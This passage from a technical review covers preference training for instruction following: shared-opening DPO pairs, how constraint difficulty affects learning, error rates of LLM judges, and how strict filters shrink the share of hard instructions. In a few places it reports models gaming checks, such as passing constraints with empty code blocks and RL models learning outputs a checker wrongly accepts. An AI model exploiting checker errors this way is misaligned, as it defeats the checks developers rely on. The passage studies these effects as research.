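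All the pairs in this experiment had shared openings. To produce them, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, in which the model writes a response in stages and tries several continuations at each stage. It completes the response from each continuation to estimate which ones lead to high scores. Two responses that branch from the same point are identical up to there. The log-probability of a response is the sum of two parts:

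$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \log \pi(\text{opening}\mid x) + \log \pi(\text{rest}\mid x, \text{opening})$$

The shared opening contributes the same amount to both responses, so it cancels in the DPO loss and training acts only on the parts that differ.

Training on pairs with shared openings gave a higher IFEval score than training on independently sampled pairs in 19 of 24 comparisons, by about half a point on average. Shared openings helped most when the margin was narrow. For pairs of four against three, the score rose from 76.7 to 79.6, probably because a shared opening removes some of the irrelevant differences that would otherwise obscure a single constraint. The search also gave some weight to the model's own judgement of whether a partial response suited the topic and tone, which could account for part of the benefit.

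Kim and colleagues don't think the gain justifies the extra complexity in ordinary use. Sampling more candidates is simpler, but in tests with 4 to 64 candidates per instruction, the trained models improved only up to about 32 and then levelled off or got slightly worse.

A gap of a point or less in these experiments could easily come from the choice of training data. Training on the tree-search pairs of four against one gave 79.5 on IFEval in one comparison and 78.5 in another, apparently because the training sets differed.

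### Harder instructions taught less

To test difficulty, the researchers varied the number of constraints in the training instructions and held the margin fixed. Every chosen response missed exactly one constraint. These are the results with independently sampled pairs.

| Constraints in training | Constraints met, chosen v. rejected | IFEval | Four-constraint test | Six-constraint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
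| 4 | 3 v. 0 | 79.7 | 38.4 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 4 v. 1 | 79.5 | 38.7 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 5 v. 2 | 77.8 | 36.4 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 3 v. 1 | 79.4 | 39.2 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 4 v. 2 | 78.6 | 37.7 | 13.6 |
| 6 | 5 v. 3 | 76.7 | 36.2 | 12.9 |

Even on a six-constraint test, models trained on four-constraint instructions scored about 2 points higher than those trained on six-constraint instructions. With shared openings, their lead was 2.8 points at a margin of two, but the scores were practically equal at a margin of three.

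Further down the table, the pairs get harder but also have less contrast relative to the instruction, because a margin of three constraints is three quarters of a four-constraint checklist but only half of a six-constraint one. Four-constraint pairs in which one response meets three constraints and the other meets one can be compared with six-constraint pairs that split five to two, since the margin is then half the checklist in both cases. Training on the four-constraint pairs still gives the higher score on the six-constraint test, 14.8 to 12.3, although the two training sets may have differed in size.

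Kim and colleagues suggest that very difficult instructions overwhelm the model. They call four constraints "moderately difficult", but four was the fewest they tried, so two or three might have worked even better. Training on six-constraint instructions still raised the six-constraint score from 7.3 to more than 12. Because the training sets were equal in size, the comparison doesn't account for hard instructions producing usable pairs less often.

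### Would tone and content behave the same way?

Kim and colleagues tested only one 8B model and only constraints that code can check. Their programs count parentheses and capital letters but don't check the quality of the study guide. A response could therefore count as perfect while doing the main task badly, and the test scores would not show it.

Results may also differ for tone and content constraints. A writer can add a seventh parenthesis without changing the rest of the text, but changing the tone affects almost every sentence. Two responses that differ only in tone may therefore give the model plenty to learn from, even though their margin is one. Content constraints are often a matter of degree, so a yes can cover anything from a passing mention to a full discussion. A simple count also treats all constraints as equal, although most users would mind a missing "TL;DR" less than a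 response on the wrong topic.

The RLCF experiments in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* show that the effect of the same training can vary with the kind of constraint. The table gives full satisfaction on FollowBench for models trained on pairs scored by programs, a judge or both.

| Scoring of the pairs | Format | Style | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0 | 87.3 | 60.0 |
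| Programs only | 62.7 | 90.7 | 59.2 |
| Judge only | 68.7 | 91.3 | 55.2 |
| Both | 64.0 | 90.7 | 66.4 |

Format and style improved with every kind of scoring, but content improved only with combined scoring. A rule that works for formatting may therefore fail for content. Kim and colleagues limit their claims to constraints that are checked by code and leave other kinds to future work.

### How many pairs to throw away

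Even if pairs with wide margins teach more, keeping only the widest can hurt performance. Viswanathan and colleagues tested two rules for choosing which pairs to keep, using judge scores and real user requests. RLCF's usual rule ranks pairs by their largest difference on any one question, while the other ranks them by the difference in their overall weighted scores. The two rules gave almost the same results on FollowBench and InFoBench when 20% or 40% of the pairs were discarded. Performance dropped sharply with both when 90% were discarded.

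The rules probably agree because a large difference on one important question also produces a large overall difference. In the invented scores used earlier to compare filters, both rules would keep the same two pairs out of five. Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that RLCF's gains come mainly from the checklist scores and not from how it selects pairs.

They take the drop at 90% as a sign that training benefits from some harder pairs, whose responses are closer in quality. This would agree with the better of Kim and colleagues' mixture results. But discarding pairs also shrank the dataset, which alone could explain the drop. Discarding 90% of 130,000 pairs leaves 13,000. With RLCF's usual two passes and 1,024 pairs per update, the model would receive only about 25 updates, compared with about 250 for the full set. The experiment is therefore good evidence against discarding nearly all the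 pairs, but it only weakly supports the idea that harder pairs are valuable in themselves.

### When the rejected response is partly right

DPO doesn't always improve on SFT. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, studied whether models still follow an instruction after small changes to its wording, details or formatting requests. Their benchmark has ten versions of each IFEval instruction, and a model gets credit only if it follows all ten. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 6,600 similar instructions, using responses by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that had passed the checks. SFT raised the score steadily, to above 45%. DPO on the same instructions did worse than SFT.

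The researchers hypothesise that penalising a rejected response too strongly could steer the model away from what the response got right, since a response that breaks one constraint may still meet the others. They draw no conclusion about which method is better.

Kim and colleagues' results support a milder version of it. When the rejected response met three of the four constraints, DPO still improved on the original model, but by much less than with a worse rejected response. With a mixture of margins, DPO beat SFT on the same chosen responses, by 78.7 to 74.8 on IFEval and by 13.6 to 7.1 on the six-constraint test.

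Several other features of Dong, Zhang and colleagues' experiment could explain why DPO did badly:

- IFEval instructions have at most three constraints, so many of the pairs must have had a margin of one.
- The rejected responses came from Llama, so they may have contained mistakes that the Qwen model seldom makes.
- DPO used the same learning rate as SFT. Kim and colleagues gave DPO a learning rate four times lower than SFT's.
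- If none of the 16 sampled responses failed, the researchers used the longest one as the rejected response, even though it had passed every check.

The last of these may have affected many pairs. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct follows 92% of the original IFEval instructions. If it did equally well on the training instructions and its failures were independent, all 16 responses would pass for about 26% of them ($0.92^{16}$). Failures cluster on difficult instructions, which would make the share higher. When all 16 passed, DPO taught the model to avoid a correct response, mainly because it was long.

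The DPO loss can make such mistakes worse. If the chosen and rejected responses both meet a constraint, their effects on it should roughly cancel. But as *Rethinking DPO* explains, the push against the rejected response can come to dominate training, and the cancellation may then fail. The paper's remedy, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r\mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)$$

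The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. However improbable the rejected response becomes, the mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times its reference probability, so pushing it down further soon stops paying off. This also protects the chosen response. For a single pair, the loss can stay at or below its starting value only if

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r\mid x)} \;\ge\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

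Since $\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r\mid x)$ is at least $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)$, the chosen response must keep at least $(1-\lambda)$ of its reference probability. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, that probability can fall by no more than half.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.5% on IFEval's strict prompt-level measure after training with Bounded-DPO, compared with 66.9% with DPO and 68.2% with DPO plus an SFT loss. Each figure comes from a single training run on general preference data, so the method's effect on pairs whose rejected responses are partly correct remains untested.

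## How often are the answers wrong, and what does that do to the data?

A judge can answer a verification question wrongly by saying yes when the response violates the constraint (a false pass) or no when the response meets it (a false fail). False passes put bad responses into the training set, while false fails remove good ones, so developers need to know both rates, not just the judge's overall accuracy.

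### Judges on single questions

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measured both rates before choosing a judge for *SEQUOR*, a benchmark of long conversations. They paired 500 constraints from real conversations with 500 tasks. For every pair, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 each wrote one answer meant to satisfy the constraint and one meant to violate it. Four judges then checked the answers.

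| Judge | False fails | False passes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, instruct version | 15.1% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 11.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 11.5% | 0.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 8.9% | 1.3% |

The false pass rates are probably higher in ordinary use than those measured here, because failed attempts to comply are harder to catch than deliberate violations, which are usually obvious. The researchers had also removed constraints on which three of these judges often disagreed. The measured false fail rates may be too high, because the researchers checked only some of the answers by hand, and a few "satisfying" answers may have broken their constraint.

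*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on mistakes that models made naturally. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 criteria with human labels. Some apply to research reports of about 7,100 tokens, and others to records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400 tokens. Judges are scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria they recognise as met and the share of violated criteria they recognise as violated, so guessing scores 50%.

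Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on the reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on the coding records, at 89.4%. Human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges are about as reliable as a person. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which An and colleagues used as the judge in UltraIF's largest run, scored only 51.6% and 61.7%. It might do better on the much shorter responses in their data, but it also did poorly on ordinary instructions in the next benchmark.

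Peng and colleagues read the best judges' explanations and found two common mistakes. Judges accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, and they added requirements of their own. In the Shakespeare example, a judge might accept a response because its first line is in Elizabethan English, or reject one for leaving out the authors' names. A judge's bias can also vary with the material. GPT-5.4 was too strict with the coding records and too lenient with the reports.

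Telling a judge to be strict does not reliably help. On the coding records, a prompt that required explicit and complete satisfaction raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) concentrated on questions that divide judges. Four judges first answered the whole checklist for each response, and the researchers dropped every question on which all four agreed. The judges then answered the remaining questions one at a time. If they now agreed, the question went into the easy set. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models reviewed their arguments, and the question went into the hard set if both reviewers reached the same verdict.

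On the easy set, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a balanced accuracy of 63.8%, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 82.9% and GPT-4o 84.4%. On the hard set, GPT-4o fell to 56.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest there, at 84.8%, but it had helped set the labels as one of the two reviewers. Human annotators agreed with the labels on 85% of a sample. Because the researchers left out the questions that all four judges answered alike, these figures underestimate accuracy on a typical checklist and are more useful for comparing judges.

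The benchmark also shows that judges are weak on different kinds of questions. Four judges each correctly answered between 79% and 87% of the questions about tone. On questions about the order of items, GPT-4o was right 61.3% of the time and GPT-oss-120B was right 94.7% of the time.

### How small can the judge be?

A filter needs many answers, so developers would like to use a small judge. Li and colleagues compared model judges of different sizes with human judges on 940 criteria from RubricHub. A model with 7 billion parameters reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement, and one with 30 billion reached 0.74. Models with 120 and 235 billion parameters did little better, scoring between 0.74 and 0.80.

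A small difference in agreement can still matter in training. When Li and colleagues used different judges for reinforcement learning, the model scored 62.3 on HealthBench with the 30-billion-parameter judge and 66.4 with the 235-billion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning uses the judge throughout training, so the difference might be smaller with a filter that uses it once.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to get better answers from very small models. They compared written yes/no verdicts with a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations after the model has processed the response and the question. The probe is the only part that needs training. These are the shares of answers, weighted by importance, that matched GPT-4o's on general instructions with six criteria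 each:

| Judge | Written verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 37.0% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 91.4% |

The smallest models evidently contain more information about whether a response meets a criterion than their written verdicts show. Part of the probe's advantage may come from learning GPT-4o's labeling patterns, since GPT-4o supplied both the training and test labels. People who checked 600 of GPT-4o's decisions agreed with 90.9%. As a reward in reinforcement learning, the 1.7B probe produced a better model than written verdicts from the 8B judge, which took 10.7 times as long. A filter could use the same kind of probe, although Xie and colleagues didn't test that use.

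### One question at a time, or all at once

In RubricEval, Pan and colleagues compared putting the whole checklist into one prompt, as An and colleagues do, with asking each question separately. With written reasoning, asking separately raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy from 70.4% to 82.2% and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's from 69.9% to 77.4%. Without reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 63.4% on whole checklists and 75.5% on separate questions.

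The comparison is somewhat unfair to whole checklists, because RubricEval includes only questions on which judges disagreed when they answered whole checklists. In RuVerBench, which doesn't have this bias, the effect of putting several questions in one prompt depended on the length of the material. It made little consistent difference for the research reports, but for the much longer coding records, every judge tested lost accuracy with four or five questions per prompt, often by more than ten points. The loss for an ordinary response of a few hundred words may therefore be modest.

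How the judge is questioned also affects how much the score depends on which judge is used. Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same responses by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CFBench. When the judges assessed the whole checklist at once without reasoning, the share of constraints met was 55% according to GPT-5.1 and 80% according to GPT-4o. When they answered each question separately with reasoning, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

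### From one question to a whole response

A filter that requires a yes to every question can go wrong at any of them. Let $a_q$ and $b_q$ be the false pass and false fail rates for one question, and suppose that the judge's errors are independent. For a checklist of *n* questions, the chance of rejecting a good response is $b$, and the chance of accepting a response that violates *k* constraints is $a_k$:

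$$b = 1-(1-b_q)^n \qquad\qquad a_k = a_q^{\,k}\,(1-b_q)^{\,n-k}$$

A longer checklist gives the judge more chances to reject a good response. With GPT-oss-120B's rates from SEQUOR, the filter would reject 39% of good responses with four questions and about 70% with ten. The judge also has more chances to catch a response with several violations. If $a_q$ is 20%, a response with one violation passes at most 20% of the time, and one with three violations less than 1% of the time. The bad responses that reach the training set therefore mostly have few violations.

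Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, measured errors on whole responses directly. Their benchmark has 820 responses to writing instructions with two to ten constraints. Of these, 391 follow the instruction fully and 429 don't. To make the failures, they changed the instruction so that a good response no longer satisfied it, which produces near misses such as a text with the right topic and tone but the wrong number of words.

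The NSVIF paper compares five ways of checking the responses, all with GPT-4.1. In the paper's own method, NSVIF, the model splits the instruction into constraints, writes programs for those that code can check, and judges the others itself. A logic solver then combines the results. The rates here are the published error counts divided by 429 and 391.

| Method | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
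| One verdict on the whole instruction | 80.9% | 0.5% |
| One verdict, with an optimised step-by-step prompt | 9.6% | 44.2% |
| Debate between three roles | 27.3% | 15.3% |
| A judge for each constraint | 18.9% | 12.5% |
| A judge and programs (NSVIF) | 5.4% | 4.6% |

The simplest method accepted four fifths of the bad responses. Judging each constraint separately, the method closest to an ordinary checklist filter, still accepted almost a fifth of them. Checking with programs removed most of the remaining errors, because GPT-4.1 tends to estimate word counts instead of counting. But a weak model can't be relied on to write the programs. With GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF did worse than a single verdict, partly because the model tried to check topics with code, using simple keyword searches.

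Su and colleagues found no clear change in NSVIF's overall accuracy between two constraints and ten, so errors may not accumulate as quickly as the formula predicts. One reason could be that the errors cluster in the same responses.

### How clean is the accepted data?

The error rates alone don't determine how many accepted responses are bad. That also depends on how many good ones there were to begin with. Let *s* be the share of candidates that truly meet every constraint, and let *a* and *b* be the false pass and false fail rates for whole responses. The filter accepts $s(1-b)$ good candidates and $(1-s)a$ bad ones, so the purity of the accepted data, the share that is truly good, is

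$$\text{purity} = \frac{s(1-b)}{s(1-b) + (1-s)\,a}$$

Suppose a judge has *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, close to GPT-4.1's rates when it judged each constraint separately, and an instruction has four constraints. If the model meets each constraint 80% of the time, independently, then *s* is $0.8^4$, or about 0.41, and purity is about 76%. If the model meets each one only 40% of the time, *s* is 0.026 and purity is about 11%, so almost nine in ten accepted responses are bad even though the judge's error rates are the same.

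Writing the formula in terms of odds makes the reason clearer:

$$\frac{\text{purity}}{1-\text{purity}} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{1-b}{a}$$

A pass from this judge multiplies the odds that a response is good by 4.5, whatever they were before. The odds rise from about 2:3 to about 3:1 on the easier instruction, but from about 1:37 to only 1:8 on the harder one. Removing every false fail would raise purity on the harder instruction only from 11% to 12%. Reaching 90% purity there would require a false pass rate below 0.3%.

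The same calculation applies to preference pairs. If developers pair a randomly chosen accepted response with a randomly chosen rejected one, the pairs would turn out as follows:

| What the pair contains | *s* = 0.41 | *s* = 0.026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good response chosen, bad one rejected | 70% | 11% |
| Both bad | 22% | 89% |
| Both good | 6% | under 0.1% |
| Bad response chosen, good one rejected | 2% | 0.3% |

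Very few pairs have the worse response marked as chosen, even on hard instructions. The main problem is pairs in which both responses are bad. Kim and colleagues' experiments showed that a model can still learn something from such a pair if the chosen response meets more constraints than the rejected one, whereas SFT trains the model to imitate any bad response that passes the filter.

The example probably exaggerates the contrast between easy and hard instructions, because it keeps *a* the same for both. Bad responses to a hard instruction tend to violate more constraints, which gives the judge more chances to catch them. If the judge's errors are independent and the model meets each constraint with probability *p*, purity becomes

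$$\text{purity} = \left(\frac{p(1-b_q)}{p(1-b_q)+(1-p)\,a_q}\right)^{n}$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checking, reports that a weak judge has a false pass rate of about 20% and a false fail rate of about 4% on single science criteria. With those rates and four constraints, purity is 82% for an easier instruction (*p* = 0.8) and 34% for a harder one (*p* = 0.4). The false pass rate for whole responses drops from 13% on the easier instruction to 4% on the harder one. Data from hard instructions is therefore purer than it would be with a fixed *a*, but still much less pure than data from easy ones.

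### When errors are not independent

These calculations fail if a judge makes the same mistake repeatedly. The risk is clearest when one model both writes and judges the responses, as in An and colleagues' work. If a model has wrongly learned that *The Tale of Genji* is Chinese, it may include the book in its list and then answer yes to "Is every recommended book Chinese?" It would pass this error nearly every time, whereas a judge that made mistakes at random would sometimes catch it.

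A second judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. On RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding records. They conclude that good judges are not interchangeable. The errors are still related, however, if overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, because independent judges of similar accuracy would then overlap by only about 4% and 7%. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

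A checker can also make the same mistake on several candidates. In one study, a checker's mistakes on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. Sampling more candidates for one instruction may therefore produce more answers that wrongly pass because of the same error.

Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which are equally likely for all equally correct responses, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response, such as its format. Asking the same judge repeatedly, as RLCF does with its 25 scores, averages out random errors but leaves systematic ones in place. In Peng and colleagues' tests, most of the accuracy gain from majority voting came within the first three to five votes.

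Random and systematic errors should affect filtered data differently. Random false passes let in a mixture of mistakes, and most examples may still meet any particular constraint. Systematic false passes let in the same mistake repeatedly, so collecting more data only gives the model more examples of it.

Most evidence about how these errors affect training comes from reinforcement learning, where random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Systematic false passes did far more damage when the model could learn to produce the responses the checker wrongly accepted. In several experiments, the model then stopped improving or collapsed.

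A one-time filter is less exposed to that kind of collapse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new responses after every update and can drift towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts. With a filter, the model generates all the candidates before the judge scores them, so a systematic error can only let in mistakes the model was already making. Repeated rounds of DPO, such as the three that An and colleagues ran, bring back part of the risk because the judge scores new responses from each updated model.

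The tolerance for random errors may not carry over to filters either. Reinforcement learning uses both accepted and rejected responses, which helps cancel random mistakes, but SFT trains only on the accepted ones. The closest parallel to a model judging itself is an experiment that put the model's own wrong answers in the answer key. Average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

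### False fails on hard problems

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that the false fail rate can be much higher for hard problems than for easy ones, although we have so far assumed it is the same for both. They had 15 models attempt 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's responses without seeing the correct answers. They sorted the problems into four equal groups by how often the models solved them. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, judges rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest.

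To find out why, Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-4o's written reasoning. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a judge that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct response. In the hard group, GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in 39.1% of its false fails. Judges' ability to spot wrong responses was not clearly linked to difficulty, except in two reasoning models, which did better on easier problems.

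How often a judge accepts wrong answers depends heavily on which model wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly accepted 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's incorrect mathematics solutions but 83% of Qwen3-32B's. Weaker models make errors that are easier to spot, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones tend to build a consistent argument on an early mistake. If the same is true when judges check constraints, a judge that works well in the first round of training may let more bad responses through as the model improves.

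If half of the good responses to the hard instruction in the earlier example were false fails, purity would fall from 11% to about 6%, and the filter would lose half of the few good responses it had. This study didn't use reinforcement learning, so its results don't depend on a changing model, but its problems had correct answers to work out. The closest parallel in a checklist is a question that takes knowledge or reasoning to answer, such as whether every recommended book is Chinese. Checking a word limit doesn't require a judge to solve anything, and a program can count words as easily for a hard instruction as for an easy one.

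## Which hard cases does the filter remove?

Even a filter that makes no mistakes changes the mix of instructions in the training set, because an instruction stays only if the model satisfies it, and the model satisfies some instructions far more often than others.

### How many instructions survive

Suppose an instruction has *k* constraints and the model meets each with probability *p*, independently of the others. A candidate then meets them all with probability $p^k$. If the filter keeps every instruction for which at least one of *N* candidates passes, the expected yield is

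$$Y = 1-(1-p^k)^N$$

A preference pair also needs a candidate that fails. The last column of this table, for four constraints and eight candidates, gives the chance of getting both:

| Chance of meeting each constraint | One candidate passes | At least one of eight passes | At least one passes and one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 92.2% | 100.0% | 47.6% |
| 0.9 | 65.6% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| 0.8 | 41.0% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
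| 0.6 | 13.0% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| 0.4 | 2.6% | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

When the chance of meeting each constraint falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the yield falls from about 98% to about 19%. Pairing also loses about half of the easiest instructions, because all eight candidates pass and there is no failing one to pair them with.

The losses depend on both the model and the filter's rule. If the filter also accepted responses that missed one of the four constraints, the yield at 0.4 would be 79% instead of 19%.

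### When failures are not independent

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested how 15 models fail as constraints accumulate. Each test instruction had one to twelve constraints, drawn from 36 types that a program can check, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs.

The chance of meeting a constraint turned out to depend on how many others there were. Averaged over the models, it followed

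$$p_k = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

so each added constraint made all the others a little harder to meet. If a model that meets 80% of single constraints declined at the same rate, it would meet only 63% of them when there were four. The yield with eight candidates would then be 74%, not 98%.

Failures within a response were close to independent. Vasileva measured an average correlation of 0.067 between failures across 601 pairs of constraints. The strongest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences will often fail an acrostic, because the acrostic uses the first letter of each sentence. Positive correlation makes a response more likely to meet every constraint. If a model meets each of two constraints half the time, it meets both 25% of the time when they are independent and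 37.5% when the correlation is 0.5.

When given eight constraints, the models met 40.7% of them on average and met all eight 5.7% of the time. If each constraint had an independent 40.7% chance of being met, all eight would be met less than 0.1% of the time. This difference doesn't show that failures were strongly correlated, because the averages combine strong and weak models, and the strong ones produced most of the full passes.

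Candidates for the same instruction are much less independent. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each instruction and counted it as solved if any attempt met every constraint. Nearly all the attempts were different texts, but the models kept failing the same instructions, so the improvement over a single attempt was only about two fifths of what independent attempts would have produced.

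The yield formula is therefore too optimistic when it uses an average pass rate. Suppose 41% of candidates pass overall. If every instruction had that pass rate, eight candidates would give a yield of 98%. But if the model always satisfied 41% of the instructions and never satisfied the rest, the yield would be 41% however many candidates developers sampled, and no instruction would produce a pair. Real data lies between these extremes.

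### Good examples, easier dataset

Suppose there are 1,000 easy instructions, where the model meets each of four constraints 80% of the time, and 1,000 hard ones, where it meets each 40% of the time. With eight independent candidates per instruction and a perfect judge, the filter keeps about 985 easy instructions and 187 hard ones. Hard instructions fall from half of the data to 16%. Every accepted response is correct, so checking them for errors would not reveal the change.

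In general, if a group of instructions makes up a share $q_g$ of the original data and has yield $Y_g$, its share after filtering is

$$q'_g = \frac{q_g\,Y_g}{\sum_h q_h\,Y_h}$$

The number of instructions doesn't appear in the formula. Starting with 20,000 instructions instead of 2,000 would give ten times as many examples of both kinds, and hard ones would still make up 16%.

Sampling more candidates doesn't help either if developers keep every response that passes, because hard instructions would supply 5.9% of the examples whether each instruction had eight candidates or 800. Extra candidates do narrow the gap if developers keep only one passing response per instruction. With 64 candidates per instruction, the yield on hard instructions would reach 81% if the candidates were independent, but Vasileva's retries suggest that they are not.

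Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proved a similar result for labelled language data. In their model, a person collects film reviews from a source where the word "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative ones. Whenever it appears in a negative review, the person rejects that review with probability *r*. Among the collected reviews that contain the word, the positive share is then

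$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

With *r* at 0.5, this share is two thirds instead of one half. Collecting more reviews in the same way only brings the measured share closer to two thirds. The same reasoning applies to the filter here, which rejects responses rather than reviews, because the chance of rejection depends on a property of the instruction.

The filter also changes the mix of constraints in the training data. In Vasileva's tests, models obeyed a ban on a particular word 90% of the time, but wrote a correct acrostic only 50% of the time and a correct hidden message 20%. A filter that requires a response to meet every constraint would therefore keep many instructions with banned words and few with hidden messages.

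Some responses pass a hard constraint by taking a shortcut. One of Vasileva's constraints required code blocks, and 82.4% of the responses that passed it had empty ones. Another required sentences whose word counts form a palindrome, and 19.4% of passing responses repeated earlier sentences in reverse order. Training on such responses would teach the shortcut instead of the intended skill, even though the instruction remains in the filtered data.

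Pairing can also remove a hard constraint while keeping its instruction. For instance, if every candidate for the Shakespeare request is in modern English, the pairs will teach the model little about tone. The method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* has this risk because it samples only two responses per instruction. A sampling temperature of 1.3 makes the responses more varied, but both can still miss the same constraint.

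### What audits have found

The clearest measurement comes from *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which examined MetaMathQA, then one of the most effective public datasets for training models in mathematics. MetaMathQA's creators had used GPT-3.5 to write new solutions to the problems in the MATH training set and kept those that reached the correct final answer. People had already graded the MATH problems from level 1 to level 5, so *DART-Math* could compare the mix of difficulty levels before and after filtering.

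Level 5 was the largest group in the original set, but 51.1% of its problems received no new solution. The level accounted for only 10.5% of the new solutions, fewer than any other level. Tong and colleagues attribute this to sampling the same number of responses for every problem, since fewer of the responses to hard problems are correct. They note that the bias is weaker in GSM8K, where most problems are easy.

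Most of the missing problems were probably solvable. When Tong and colleagues sampled enough responses from DeepSeekMath models, they got at least one correct answer to over 99% of the problems in MATH500, a subset of the test set. One 7-billion-parameter model passed 90% after a little over 100 attempts per problem. Some of those answers may have been lucky, because the check covers only the final answer. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that half of the level 5 problems were faulty.

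A more recent breakdown covers instructions about images. In *VISA*, Zeng, Tan and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-27B to write instructions and responses, with an average of 4.87 constraints per instruction. Programs and judges checked the responses. They then had Qwen3.5-4B, the smaller model they planned to train, attempt each of the 15,668 accepted instructions, and graded each instruction by how many constraints the model failed.

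| Difficulty for the model in training | Share of accepted instructions |
|---|---|
| Easy | 82.6% |
| Medium | 15.9% |
| Hard | 1.5% |

Only about 235 instructions were hard, even though VISA favours types of constraint that the smaller model often fails. Zeng and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the model's strong basic ability. The filter may also have contributed, but the breakdown covers only accepted instructions, so it doesn't show how many hard ones the filter removed.

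The smaller model's failure rate also varied by constraint type. It failed 11.6% of counting constraints and 8.1% of format constraints, but only 0.16% of style constraints. Style constraints may be easier for it, or the judge may grade them leniently.

VISA also shows how a dataset can become easier even when no examples are discarded. When a response fails, the system tries up to three repairs, and 34.7% of the accepted examples passed only after at least one repair. Some repairs edit the response, but others rewrite the instruction or simplify its constraints. An example with a simplified instruction still counts towards the yield, although the original hard case is no longer in the dataset.

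For text instructions, An and colleagues report only overall pass rates, not broken down by difficulty or number of constraints. The 85% pass rate for SFT could mean that every kind of instruction passed 85% of the time, or that four fifths of the instructions passed 98% of the time and the hardest fifth only 33%. UltraIF's published results therefore don't show whether its filter had the same effect as MetaMathQA's.

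Losing hard instructions doesn't necessarily make a model worse. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, models learned more from instructions with four constraints than from those with six. But there is some evidence that favouring either easy or hard examples has drawbacks. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared random selection with methods that deliberately select training data by difficulty, using two models and three datasets. Random selection often worked as well or better. It also always gave the subset most similar to the full data, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The paper suggests that selecting by difficulty can narrow what a model learns about a task. A strict filter also selects by difficulty, though unintentionally, so it may have the same effect.

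### The case for removing unsolved instructions

Some instructions have no correct response. Vasileva built test instructions by combining constraints at random and used a program to reject combinations whose constraints could not all be met. The program rejected about 32% of combinations of four constraints and about 98% of combinations of twelve. Without it, nearly all the unsolved instructions with twelve constraints would have been impossible to satisfy.

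*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) faced the same problem when adding as many as ten constraints to an instruction, so it checks each new constraint against those already chosen. For instance, if the response must have at least *N* paragraphs, no other constraint may limit it to fewer than 10*N* words. UltraIF has no such check, so some of its instructions may contain contradictions.

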